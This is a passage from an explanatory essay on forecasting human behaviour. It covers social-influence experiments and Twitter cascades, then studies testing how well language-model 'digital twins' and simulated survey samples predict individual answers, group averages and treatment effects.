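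Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this kind of influence with real listeners. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started from zero.

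The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the independent visitors. Better songs did better on average in the eight worlds. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Popular songs also took a larger share of the downloads in every world than among the independent visitors.

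The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version the songs appeared in a random grid, and in the second they appeared in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more noticeable. The second version produced more inequality and more unpredictability. Salganik and Watts (2009) later found similar results with 2,930 participants who differed considerably in age, background and taste.

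Salganik, Dodds and Watts concluded that this unpredictability is inherent, and that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove it. Their conclusion is convincing for a forecaster who knows the songs and the audience's general tastes, because these were the same in every world, but less so for one who also knows exactly who will arrive first and what each of them likes. The experiment can't distinguish pure chance from small differences between the early visitors, although no record company would know those differences in advance.

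Forecasting becomes much easier once the early choices are visible. In the two-song example, a forecaster who waits for the first 100 listeners can predict the final share with a typical error of about five percentage points or less.

### How far a post will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call this waiting "peeking". To find out how well anyone could predict a post's success before it went out, they used 852 million Twitter posts containing links from February 2015. They trained models on posts from the first three weeks and tried to predict how many times users would share each post from the last week.

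Information about the content, such as its website, subject and earlier popularity, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. Adding how often users had shared that person's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with the most complete data. That measure alone did almost as well as all the information combined.

The researchers took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation was random. The evidence for this is weak, because their data included a post's topic but not whether the post was funny, shocking or well written. A system that could assess those qualities might explain some of the variation that their models did not.

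Their simulations provide stronger evidence. In an artificial network of 7 million users, the researchers controlled how contagious each post was and released it 1,000 times from the same user. A forecaster who knew the user and the exact contagiousness could reach an R² of 0.93 if all posts were equally contagious. If contagiousness typically varied by 15% around its average, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, because the more contagious posts spread further and more erratically. Small errors in judging contagiousness lowered R² further. These figures depend on a simplified model of sharing and on R², which a few enormous successes can dominate.

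Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study whose predictions for single posts had an R² of only about 0.34. When the posts were grouped by predicted size, however, each group's average prediction matched its average result almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. A marketing firm could use such a model to plan a thousand posts, but not to promise a client that a particular post would become popular.

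### Habits, departures and hits

An accuracy of 93% for locations and an R² of 0.48 for posts measure different things, so we can't conclude from them alone that individuals are more predictable than crowds. Comparing outcomes when similar conditions recur is more informative. Most people return to the same place at the same hour of the week, but eight groups of similar listeners made different songs into hits.

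Some collective behaviour is very regular too. The crowd model's accuracy barely changed during the pandemic, because people leaving a given district kept going to much the same destinations.

*One rule does not fit all* tested a standard model of how people explore new places and return to old ones. The model accurately reproduced the population's movements but fitted many individuals poorly, including people who explored in bursts.

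Maria's manager could use her phone's location history to predict with some confidence that she will be at the office at ten on Tuesday. If she is thinking of resigning, the useful prediction would be her first visit to another employer, but her own location history is least informative about places she has never been.

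## Simulating named individuals with language models

A language model can read about Maria and then answer any question that someone can put into words. It can therefore try to predict how she would respond to something new, such as an offer to work from home four days a week, which her location history can't show. A *digital twin* is a language model given one real person's data and told to answer or choose as that person would. Firms already sell simulated respondents to market researchers, and several research teams have tested how closely twins match the people they represent.

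### Building and testing a twin

A researcher first collects a large amount of information about a person, usually from an interview or a long questionnaire. The researcher puts this information in the model's prompt, tells the model to answer as that person, and asks it a question the person has also answered, leaving the person's answer out of the prompt. The researcher then compares the two answers and repeats this for many questions and people.

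Most digital twins involve no extra training. The model's only information about the person comes from the prompt, and it fills the gaps with what it has learned about people in general. Some teams also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on many participants' answers.

Many of these teams use the public dataset presented in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025). It covers 2,058 people in the United States, who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) adopts a test in which the model receives a person's answers to 500 questions and predicts their answers to 88 other questions.

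For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, starting with the person's life story, and made up its own follow-up questions. The participants then completed a personality questionnaire, five games for real money, five experiments and the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

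A twin could score well by copying an answer from the transcript. To prevent this, the researchers compared every GSS question with every interview question and dropped 27 GSS questions that were too similar. Some twins also had the person's other survey answers in the prompt, but never the answers they had to predict. The first version of the study used GPT-4o. The results below come from a revised version, released in November 2026, that uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds several comparisons.

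### What the interviews added

| Method | GSS answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Fine-tuned model with demographic facts only | 62.2% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees | 72.6% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
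| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics did just about one point better than a forecaster who gives everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers together gained another 12 points, which took the twins two-thirds of the way from that forecaster's accuracy to people's consistency with their own answers. This is good evidence that a language model can make person-specific predictions of attitudes that are much better than reference-class ones.

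Decision trees, an older and much simpler method, did almost as well as the best twin without fine-tuning. But a decision tree must be trained on other people's answers to the question it is predicting, while the twin can also be used on questions that nobody has answered yet. The fine-tuned model had the information available to both methods and came within about four points of people's own consistency.

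Park and colleagues also looked at how the interviews helped. For about one question in ten, the person had effectively stated the answer in the interview. For about four in ten, the interview gave the model a basis for inferring it. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The exact words mattered little, since replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Randomly removing 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points.

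### Why "85%" did not mean 85% of answers

The first version of the study became known for finding that twins matched people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The twins in that version predicted 68.85% of answers correctly, and people repeated 81.25% of their own. The 85% is the first number divided by the second, though it's easy to misread as the share of answers the twins predicted correctly.

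The ratio allows for people's own inconsistency, but it also makes weak methods look stronger. With the November figures, the best twin without fine-tuning scores 92% (72.8/79.5), giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, and answering at random scores 44%.

Using a better language model helped little. Twins with interviews predicted about 69% of answers correctly with GPT-4o in the original version and about 69% with Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, in the revised version. The comparison isn't exact, because the revised version left out the 27 overlapping questions and people were slightly less consistent on the remaining ones.

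Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, the firm that promises to predict human behaviour in any situation, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the firm existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Games for real money

In the five games, participants made choices that affected how much they and other players earned. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction was from the person's choice.

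Predicting the average choice for everyone gave a typical error of 0.28, compared with 0.27 for twins given demographic facts and 0.29 for twins given interviews and survey answers. The differences between the types of twin were small enough to be due to chance, so two hours of conversation did not measurably improve the predictions. People's choices were fairly consistent, since those they made two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21.

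The fine-tuned model did better, at 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. A single answer can beat predicting the average because the median, the middle choice when all choices are ranked, produces the smallest typical error of this kind. So the model had learned something about the games but almost nothing about who would play them differently.

The researchers trace the twins' failure to *hyper-rationality*, a tendency to maximise earnings more than real people do. They measured eight distortions in the twins' answers, most of which concerned the whole sample. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced seven of them by about half but had no effect on hyper-rationality. After fine-tuning, the model made the opposite error and contributed too much to the other players.

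### Nineteen new studies

Well-known surveys and experiments may be in language models' training data, which could make twins look more accurate than they are. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore tested twins mostly on new material. They recruited 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 sample for 19 further studies, which measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms, willingness to share misinformation and likelihood of applying for a particular job. The twins ran mainly on GPT-4.1, and each had one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

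The researchers used two scores. *Accuracy* is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. *Correlation* measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that give higher answers. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise in exact step with people's, and 0 if there is no relationship.

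| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were not significantly more accurate than twins given only demographic facts, and barely more accurate than a model given no information about the person. Their correlation was clearly higher but still low, at 0.197, so their answers accounted for roughly 4% (0.197 squared) of the differences between people. Even the model with no personal information had a correlation slightly above zero, because some studies showed different participants different versions of a question. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but no set-up had an average correlation above 0.232.

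Accuracy can be high when correlation is zero. Suppose Maria's firm asks six engineers to rate their agreement with "I expect to be working here in a year" from 1 to 7, and two companies supply twins of all six.

| Engineer | Real answer | Company A's twin | Company B's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Carla | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Eva | 4 | 5 | 2 |
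| Finn | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Accuracy** | | **0.86** | **0.67** |
| **Correlation** | | **0** | **1** |

Company A's twins score well on accuracy because every answer is close to the engineers' average of 5. But they don't show who is thinking of leaving, since Maria and Eva have the same predicted answer as Carla and Finn. Company B's twins are always two points too low, which makes them no more accurate than random answers would be on average, but they correctly identify Maria and Eva as the least committed. Company B's twins are therefore more useful to a manager deciding whom to talk to first.

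The twins also predicted the group's average answer inaccurately. For a typical outcome, the twins' average differed from the people's average by 0.352 standard deviations of people's answers. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would be roughly as accurate. Adding more twins would not reduce an error that they share.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which twins misrepresent people. The first is *insufficient individuation*, meaning that the twins are too much alike. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, twins' answers varied less than people's. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the one the model gave with no personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to the real person's (0.252 away). The second is *stereotyping*. The full twins' answers were even closer (0.132 away) to those of twins given only demographic facts. Although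 the full twins were built from plenty of information about each person, their predictions were often something like reference-class predictions.

These distances make twins look somewhat worse than they are, because a person's answers include random variation that no twin could match, whereas two prompts to the same model share all of that model's tendencies. But in similar tests, Park and colleagues found that twins can avoid both problems. Their twins built from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation on 75% of questions and with the real person on only 61%. Twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a prediction based on demographics.

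*Representation bias* means that twins imitate some groups better than others. In the 19 studies, they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious habits. The fourth distortion is *ideological bias*. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, the twins' answers expressed a better opinion of other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive.

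The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, also appeared here. Twins answered questions that had a correct answer almost perfectly, and they failed to reproduce some common errors of judgment. One study tested the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option applies if they do nothing. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data described the classic experiment. A twin can therefore reproduce a famous human error without being a good model of the person.

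### The same twins can pass one test and fail another

Toubia and colleagues' first tests of the Twin-2K-500 twins looked encouraging, with accuracy at 88% of people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues used twins of the same people and found that they could hardly tell one person from another. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain most of this conflict by dividing each answer into four parts:

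answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view on this question + noise

Suppose Maria gives 72 out of 100 to the statement "I would take a pay cut to work from home." The average answer is 55. She rates most things 3 points higher than other people do, she likes this idea enough to add another 20 points, and she happens to answer 6 points lower than usual that day. Her answer is therefore 55 + 3 + 20 − 6 = 72.

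A twin can score well on accuracy by getting only the first part right, as company A's twins did. Ahn and colleagues therefore compared twins with a forecast that uses no information about the person, only the average of other people's answers to each question. In all four datasets they examined, this forecast was more accurate than the twins, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a scale of 100. On the original Twin-2K-500 test, its accuracy was 93% of people's own consistency, compared with 89% for the twins.

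The researchers then used questions that the same people had answered twice, about four weeks apart, to see what the twins had missed. Noise made up 39% of the variation around the average answers, general tendencies 6%, and particular views the remaining 55%. The twins captured about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the particular views. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of the particular views, so most of what the twins missed was not random.

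Some of the missing information was in the prompts. A ridge regression, a standard statistical method, on the same records accounted for 15% of the variation around the averages, compared with 5% for the twins. Like the decision trees, it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question. The result fits the view of Dokyun Lee, one of the researchers, that language models have no general foundation to apply in a new situation.

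But the twins with interviews and survey answers beat guessing the most common answer by more than 13 points. A major reason for the difference is probably how closely the new questions resemble the old ones. Park and colleagues removed duplicates, but their twins still used a person's attitudes on some topics to predict attitudes on related ones from the same survey. The Twin-2K-500 twins show the same pattern. On ten questions about policy support, they captured about a quarter of people's particular views, whereas on 29 questions of other kinds they captured less than 1%. Information about a person's politics in the prompt helps a lot in predicting whether they support a carbon tax, but not much in predicting how they would price a used textbook.

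### Facts about German households

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report a much higher correlation of 0.590. They built twins of 500 people from the Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984. The most detailed prompts contained 38 demographic facts and the answers to 728 other questions. The researchers tested the twins on 183 further questions and compared several open models and ways of writing the prompt.

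The most accurate twins scored 78.8%. In a separate comparison with one of the models, adding all of a person's data improved accuracy by up to 10.8 percentage points over a prompt with no personal information. Peng and colleagues had found a gain of only 1.4 points. Personal data helped most on questions the model usually got wrong without it.

Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German data reveal more about each person than the personality and reasoning tests in Twin-2K-500. They may be right, but their test questions were also easier to relate to the prompt. They drew the 183 questions at random from the same pool as the 728, after removing near-duplicates. A twin might therefore be given a family's rent and have to predict something else about its home. Only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while far more dealt with jobs, housing, income and migration.

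Even German twins with only demographic facts had correlations between 0.25 and 0.36, higher than those of the American twins with 500 answers. This supports the idea that the questions explain much of the difference. The German result shows that a model can fill in missing facts about a household from hundreds of related facts, which is useful to a firm with incomplete customer records. It is much weaker evidence that the model could predict the household's reaction to a new product.

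### Average people and unusual people

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates how a weak baseline can make a digital twin look more accurate than it is. Language models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and filled in a 60-question personality test as each person. The researchers then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five traits, such as extraversion and openness to experience, and compared them with each person's real scores.

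GPT-4's typical error for openness was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. Two smaller models that had read none of the person's posts did slightly better than GPT-4, at 0.47. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people, 0.4 for those in the middle and 1.1 for the least open quarter. These Facebook users were unusually open on the whole, so a model that assumed everyone was open would have been right about most of them and badly wrong about the rest.

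Reading a person's posts helped some models with some traits, but giving a model more posts did not reliably reduce its error. The study tested only GPT-4 and three small open models, all old by late 2026, and a typical user had written fewer than 900 words. Its negative result therefore can't be extended to a current model given a two-hour interview. The study does show why researchers should report errors for unusual people separately. A forecaster who always guesses near the average does worst on these people, whose behaviour is hardest to guess without knowing them.

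Correlations can mislead too, depending on how they are calculated. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people, one question at a time. They point out that Park and colleagues calculated them across each person's answers, which tends to give higher numbers. For example, most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin with an ordinary personality will have traits in roughly the right order for almost anyone.

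In the November results for personality, for example, twins given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's real traits, yet their typical error was 0.65, the same as from predicting the average score for everyone. Interviews and survey answers raised the correlation only to 0.86 but cut the error to 0.47. The fall in error is the better sign that the twins captured something about each individual.

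### A participant's next choice

Psychologists have also trained language models on people's choices in experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) set out to build one model that could predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They converted 160 experiments, containing 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, into text and called the collection Psych-101. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%.

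In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. The fine-tuned model, Centaur, takes as input the instructions and everything this participant has chosen and won so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. The prediction is specific to this person because it uses their own recent behaviour, and it concerns a choice they will make within seconds.

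The researchers scored these probabilities with the *negative log-likelihood*. If a model gave probability p to the choice a person made, its score for that choice was −ln(p), so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without fine-tuning 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models of each task 0.56. These averages mean that Centaur gave a typical choice a probability of about 64%, Llama 56% and the specialised models 57%. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that were not in its training data.

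Centaur's size does not explain its accuracy for new participants in familiar experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a model with fewer than a hundredth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) can match a reproduction of Centaur on that test. Larger models, however, had an advantage on new kinds of experiment.

In 2026 many of the same researchers released Psych-201, a larger collection with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) used these data to test whether predictions of a participant's choices improve when the transcript begins with details such as the person's age, gender, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results. The details had almost no effect (−0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations). One possible reason is that the transcript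 already showed the person's earlier choices in the experiment, which may be a better guide to the next choice than age or education.

The same tests suggest that hyper-rationality comes partly from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further to be helpful and give correct answers. Binz and colleagues found that this second stage consistently made models worse at predicting people, especially in reasoning tasks, and that the decline was larger in newer models. People rely on shortcuts and make mistakes, and a model trained to avoid mistakes may no longer predict them. Most twins run on such assistants. Centaur shows that further training can also improve predictions if the training data consist of human choices. But when Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because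 their questions were too different from its training data.

A model can also predict choices without modelling the mind that makes them. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He says the researchers first presented Centaur as a unified model of cognition, but toned down that claim when they published the work in a journal as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. A forecaster who only wants to know which slot machine someone will pick next can ignore this objection. It matters more for non-statistical predictions, which need a model of why a particular person acts and what would change their mind.

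### From answers to actions

Even a twin that predicted every survey answer perfectly would not directly predict what the person does. Survey answers are often a useful guide to actions, though, as people's stated hopes about having children were in the Dutch contest.

Interviews and survey answers did not help predict behavior in the money games, which come closest to testing actions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but not whether they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. Someone may sincerely describe herself as generous and still keep most of the money when nobody will find out. People may also answer insincerely. Peng and colleagues found that twins matched people less well on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and that they tended to give that answer.

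More interviews may therefore be the wrong way to predict actions. Centaur's successes came from data on what a person had just done in the same task, and a person's earlier answer to a question was a far better guide than a description of that person. Park and colleagues propose adding records of behaviour to the prompt. They cite earlier work in which a model predicted what someone did later, with well-calibrated confidence, from a record of that person's everyday computer use, collected with consent.

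Suppose Maria's manager builds a twin from her staff surveys and asks it whether she will resign this year. The twin will predict her answer on a form, and she may not tell her employer that she is looking for another job. To test such predictions properly, the firm would need to build twins of several hundred employees and get a probability of resignation from each. A year later, it would check whether the twins had predicted who left better than a simple table of resignation rates by age and length of service.

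## Whether language models predict groups better than individuals

Maria's firm may care more about how many people will resign than about who will. Twins that can't tell Maria from her colleagues could still get the total right if their mistakes about individuals cancelled out, as they did for the 10,000 independent voters. But twins that run on the same language model also share its mistakes, and averaging does not remove those.

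### More twins, the same mistake

Suppose researchers want to know the average answer to a question, and people's answers have a standard deviation of σ. If they ask n randomly chosen people, the expected squared error of the average is σ²/n. If they ask n twins instead, and twins' answers are typically too high or too low by an amount b, the expected squared error is

b² + s²/n

where s is the standard deviation of the twins' answers. Adding twins shrinks only the second term.

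Peng and colleagues found a typical gap of 0.352 standard deviations, which makes b² equal to 0.124σ². A sample of n real people has the same expected squared error when n is 1/0.124, or about eight, which they round to ten. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in standard deviations, assuming twins' answers vary as much as people's.

| Number asked | Real people | Twins |
|---|---|---|
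| 10 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Averages are easier to predict in the sense that an error of 0.35 standard deviations is much smaller than the error in guessing one person's answer. But averages are also easy to measure, and a survey of a few dozen people would estimate them more accurately than the twins did. The twins' average did not differ significantly from the people's in 59 of the 164 outcomes, but a researcher who had only the twins would not know which 59.

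Human surveys can share mistakes too. According to *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), the magazine *Literary Digest* received 2.4 million mock ballots before the 1936 American election and wrongly predicted that Alfred Landon would win. It had found respondents through telephone and car registries, which over-represented richer people and Republicans. George Gallup correctly predicted Franklin Roosevelt's victory with a sample of 50,000. In the American midterms of November 2026, Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). Morris mostly blames the pollsters' models of who would vote. Simulated polls therefore have to be judged against human polls that are sometimes wrong by several points.

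### Silicon samples

A *silicon sample* is a set of simulated survey respondents. Dahiya, whose employer sells such simulations, credits the term to a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. They gave a language model descriptions of real people's social backgrounds and reproduced the distribution of opinions in many subgroups. They did not test whether each simulated person gave the same answers as the real one.

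Later tests have been less encouraging, even about distributions. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested twins of thousands of members of Pew's American survey panel, using Claude Opus 4.6. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages differed from the human ones by an average of 12 points. On about 28% of the questions, the average difference was more than 15 points.

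The twins were often nearly unanimous when people were divided. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of twins but only 42% of people said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries. All the twins said China's influence was growing, compared with 62% of people.

A model can produce this uniformity even if it estimates accurately how opinion divides. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of choosing A, and a twin of each voter gives the most likely answer. The twins will match about 60% of the voters but will predict that A gets every vote. If the twins instead choose A at random 60% of the time, they will predict A's share accurately but match only about 52% of the voters (0.6² + 0.4²). The best guesses about individuals can therefore add up to a bad forecast for the group. Dahiya also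 blames the training that turns language models into assistants for making their answers less varied.

Current events caused other errors. Pew's human surveys found that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but the twins' estimate was 46% both times. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) notes that approval had last been that high in February 2025. The twins were close for Democrats but overestimated approval among Republicans by up to 19 points.

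Some errors depend on the model. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which each of two models came within five points of the human results, and the lists differ considerably. For example, GPT-5.1 did well on a question about whether immigration officers may cover their faces, but Claude missed by 21 points. Combining several models might therefore cancel some errors, but not errors the models share. Pew ran both models with little reasoning, so its results don't show the best current systems can do.

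More information about each person can make a silicon sample more varied. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated older Europeans' attitudes to retirement and money. When digital twins were given only demographic facts, their answers were too close to the average and showed too much knowledge of finance. Both faults were smaller, but still present, in twins given about 175 survey answers.

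### Starting from a known average

A model can also predict a group's percentages directly, without simulating any of its members. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) fine-tuned a language model on more than 12 million published sets of percentages from about 40 countries. Each set showed how one group, such as women aged 25 to 34 in one country, answered one question. The model receives the national result and predicts how the group differs from it.

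Imam measured error as the share of a group's predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result. If a group splits 60/25/15 among three options and the forecast is 50/30/20, the error is 10%. The test covered 278 questions that the model had not seen in training, though nearly all came from familiar survey series.

| Forecast for each group | Average error |
|---|---|
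| The national result | 5.6% |
| The national result plus the group's last known gap from it | 5.5% |
| A statistical model of the group's usual gap | 5.1% |
| The fine-tuned language model | 4.5% |

On another set of new questions, general-purpose models without this training did better than Imam's model. Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model. On opinion surveys from familiar series, Imam's model correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the differences between groups and their country, compared with 77% for the statistical model and 81–83% for two versions of Claude. Most survey releases newer than the underlying language model repeated old questions. On these newer releases, assuming that a group still differed from its country by as much as in the last survey did better than Imam's model.

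These errors are far smaller than Pew's 12 points, but the two tests are not comparable because Imam's model was given the national result, which Pew's twins had to predict. Predicting that 37% of the country approves of the president is the hardest part of the forecast.

In Imam's example of a planned metro closure, the model's prediction depended heavily on whether it had a starting figure. A standard transport formula predicted that 9.3% of affected riders would drive, travel less or change their travel times. When the model was given this figure and could adjust it, it predicted 11.8%, with larger changes among riders under 40. Without the figure, it predicted 45%, and its answers hardly changed with the length of the delay. Imam's company sells a simulation platform based on the model.

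### What difference an intervention makes

An experiment measures a *treatment effect*, which is how much an intervention changes an average outcome. Predicting this effect can be easier than predicting the average itself, because an error that is the same with and without the intervention may cancel out. If twins overstate support for a tax by 15 points whether or not they have read a campaign message, the difference between the two averages still gives the message's correct effect.

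In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 American survey experiments. Across 476 treatment effects, the correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved, but the model overestimated the sizes of the effects. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a similar correlation for GPT-4, 0.89, in one large study of emotions and gender. The combined forecasts of 119 experts reached 0.87, and the older GPT-3.5 reached only 0.07.

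Training on human responses can improve such simulations. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and trained a family of models called SOCRATES on them. In studies the models had not seen, the best one matched the distribution of people's answers 13% better than GPT-4o. Dahiya notes that this kind of training can make predictions of single answers less accurate, the same conflict between predicting individuals and predicting groups as in the voting example.

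In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, the most recent test, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the effects directly, without simulating participants. The models had no internet access, and she used only results that became public after each model's knowledge cutoff. For 862 effects from 21 papers, the median error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

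To compare these forecasts with the twins, we can calculate how large an experiment would be equally accurate. Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145 on the results for which she could subtract the studies' own sampling error. An experiment with n people in each of two groups has an expected squared error of about 2/n in these units, so the forecasts were about as accurate as a new experiment with 138 people per group. But most of the effects were small, so predicting no effect every time was already as accurate as an experiment with 52 people per group.

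The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful. Vivalt asked the models for ranges that should contain 80% of the results. For five of the six models, the ranges contained 75–83% of the results, and results with wider ranges were harder to predict. This is strong evidence that current models can forecast some effects on groups, though it covers few papers, all with detailed plans, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to predict.

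Simulated people can look realistic and still give wrong estimates of treatment effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The language models' errors for individual answers were only 7% larger than those of simple regressions, but their errors for treatment effects were about twice as large. Adding examples from similar participants to the prompt made individual answers more accurate but usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

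The worst errors were in simulating actions. People's belief in climate change correlated only weakly with what they did in the experiment (0.11), but the simulated people acted much more consistently with their beliefs (0.39 in one model). Li and Ji used small models that were old by late 2026, so Vivalt's results are a better guide to current accuracy. Li and Ji's experiment still shows why a company can't validate a simulated advertising test just by checking that its simulated customers' answers look ordinary.

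### Ranking and size

Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects is 1, although every prediction is three times too large. A campaign that has already decided to send one message would choose the most effective one. But if a message is worth paying for only when it raises support by at least three points, the campaign would wrongly conclude that all three are worth sending.

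A model can rank the messages just by identifying which are more persuasive. To predict the sizes of the effects, it must also account for how many people will pay attention, how firmly they already hold their views and how the survey measures a change. An error about any of these can make all the predicted effects too large or too small without changing their order.

A few real experiments can correct this kind of error. If the first message raises support by one point instead of the predicted three, the campaign can divide the other predictions by three. This works only if the model exaggerates all the effects by a similar factor. Newer models may need less correction. In Vivalt's data, each extra point in Astra's prediction went with an average of 0.86 extra points in the real effect.

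The effects of combined causes are harder to predict than those of single causes. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects from 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. An example of an interaction is a message that works on young people but backfires with older ones.

### When a twin can replace a respondent

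Researchers can correct the error that twins share by also surveying some real people. Suppose Maria's firm surveys 100 randomly chosen employees about job satisfaction, and they average 60 out of 100. Twins of the same 100 employees average 71, and twins of the other 1,900 average 70. The first group of twins is 11 points too high, so the firm subtracts 11 from the second group's 70 to get a corrected average of 59.

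This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. With n surveyed people and N others who have only twins, the estimate is

λ × (average of the N twins) + average of (real answer − λ × twin's answer) over the n people

The number λ sets how much weight the twins get. At 1 the result is 59, and at 0 it is the human average of 60. The twins contribute only the one-point difference, which suggests that the 100 people surveyed are slightly more satisfied than their colleagues. This difference is useful only if the twins of satisfied employees tend to score higher than the twins of dissatisfied ones. Otherwise it is noise, and the best λ is 0.

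Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use the term *statistical substitutability* for the extent to which twins reduce the number of real people a study needs without making its conclusions less reliable. If ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins', the largest possible reduction in the variance of the estimate is

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

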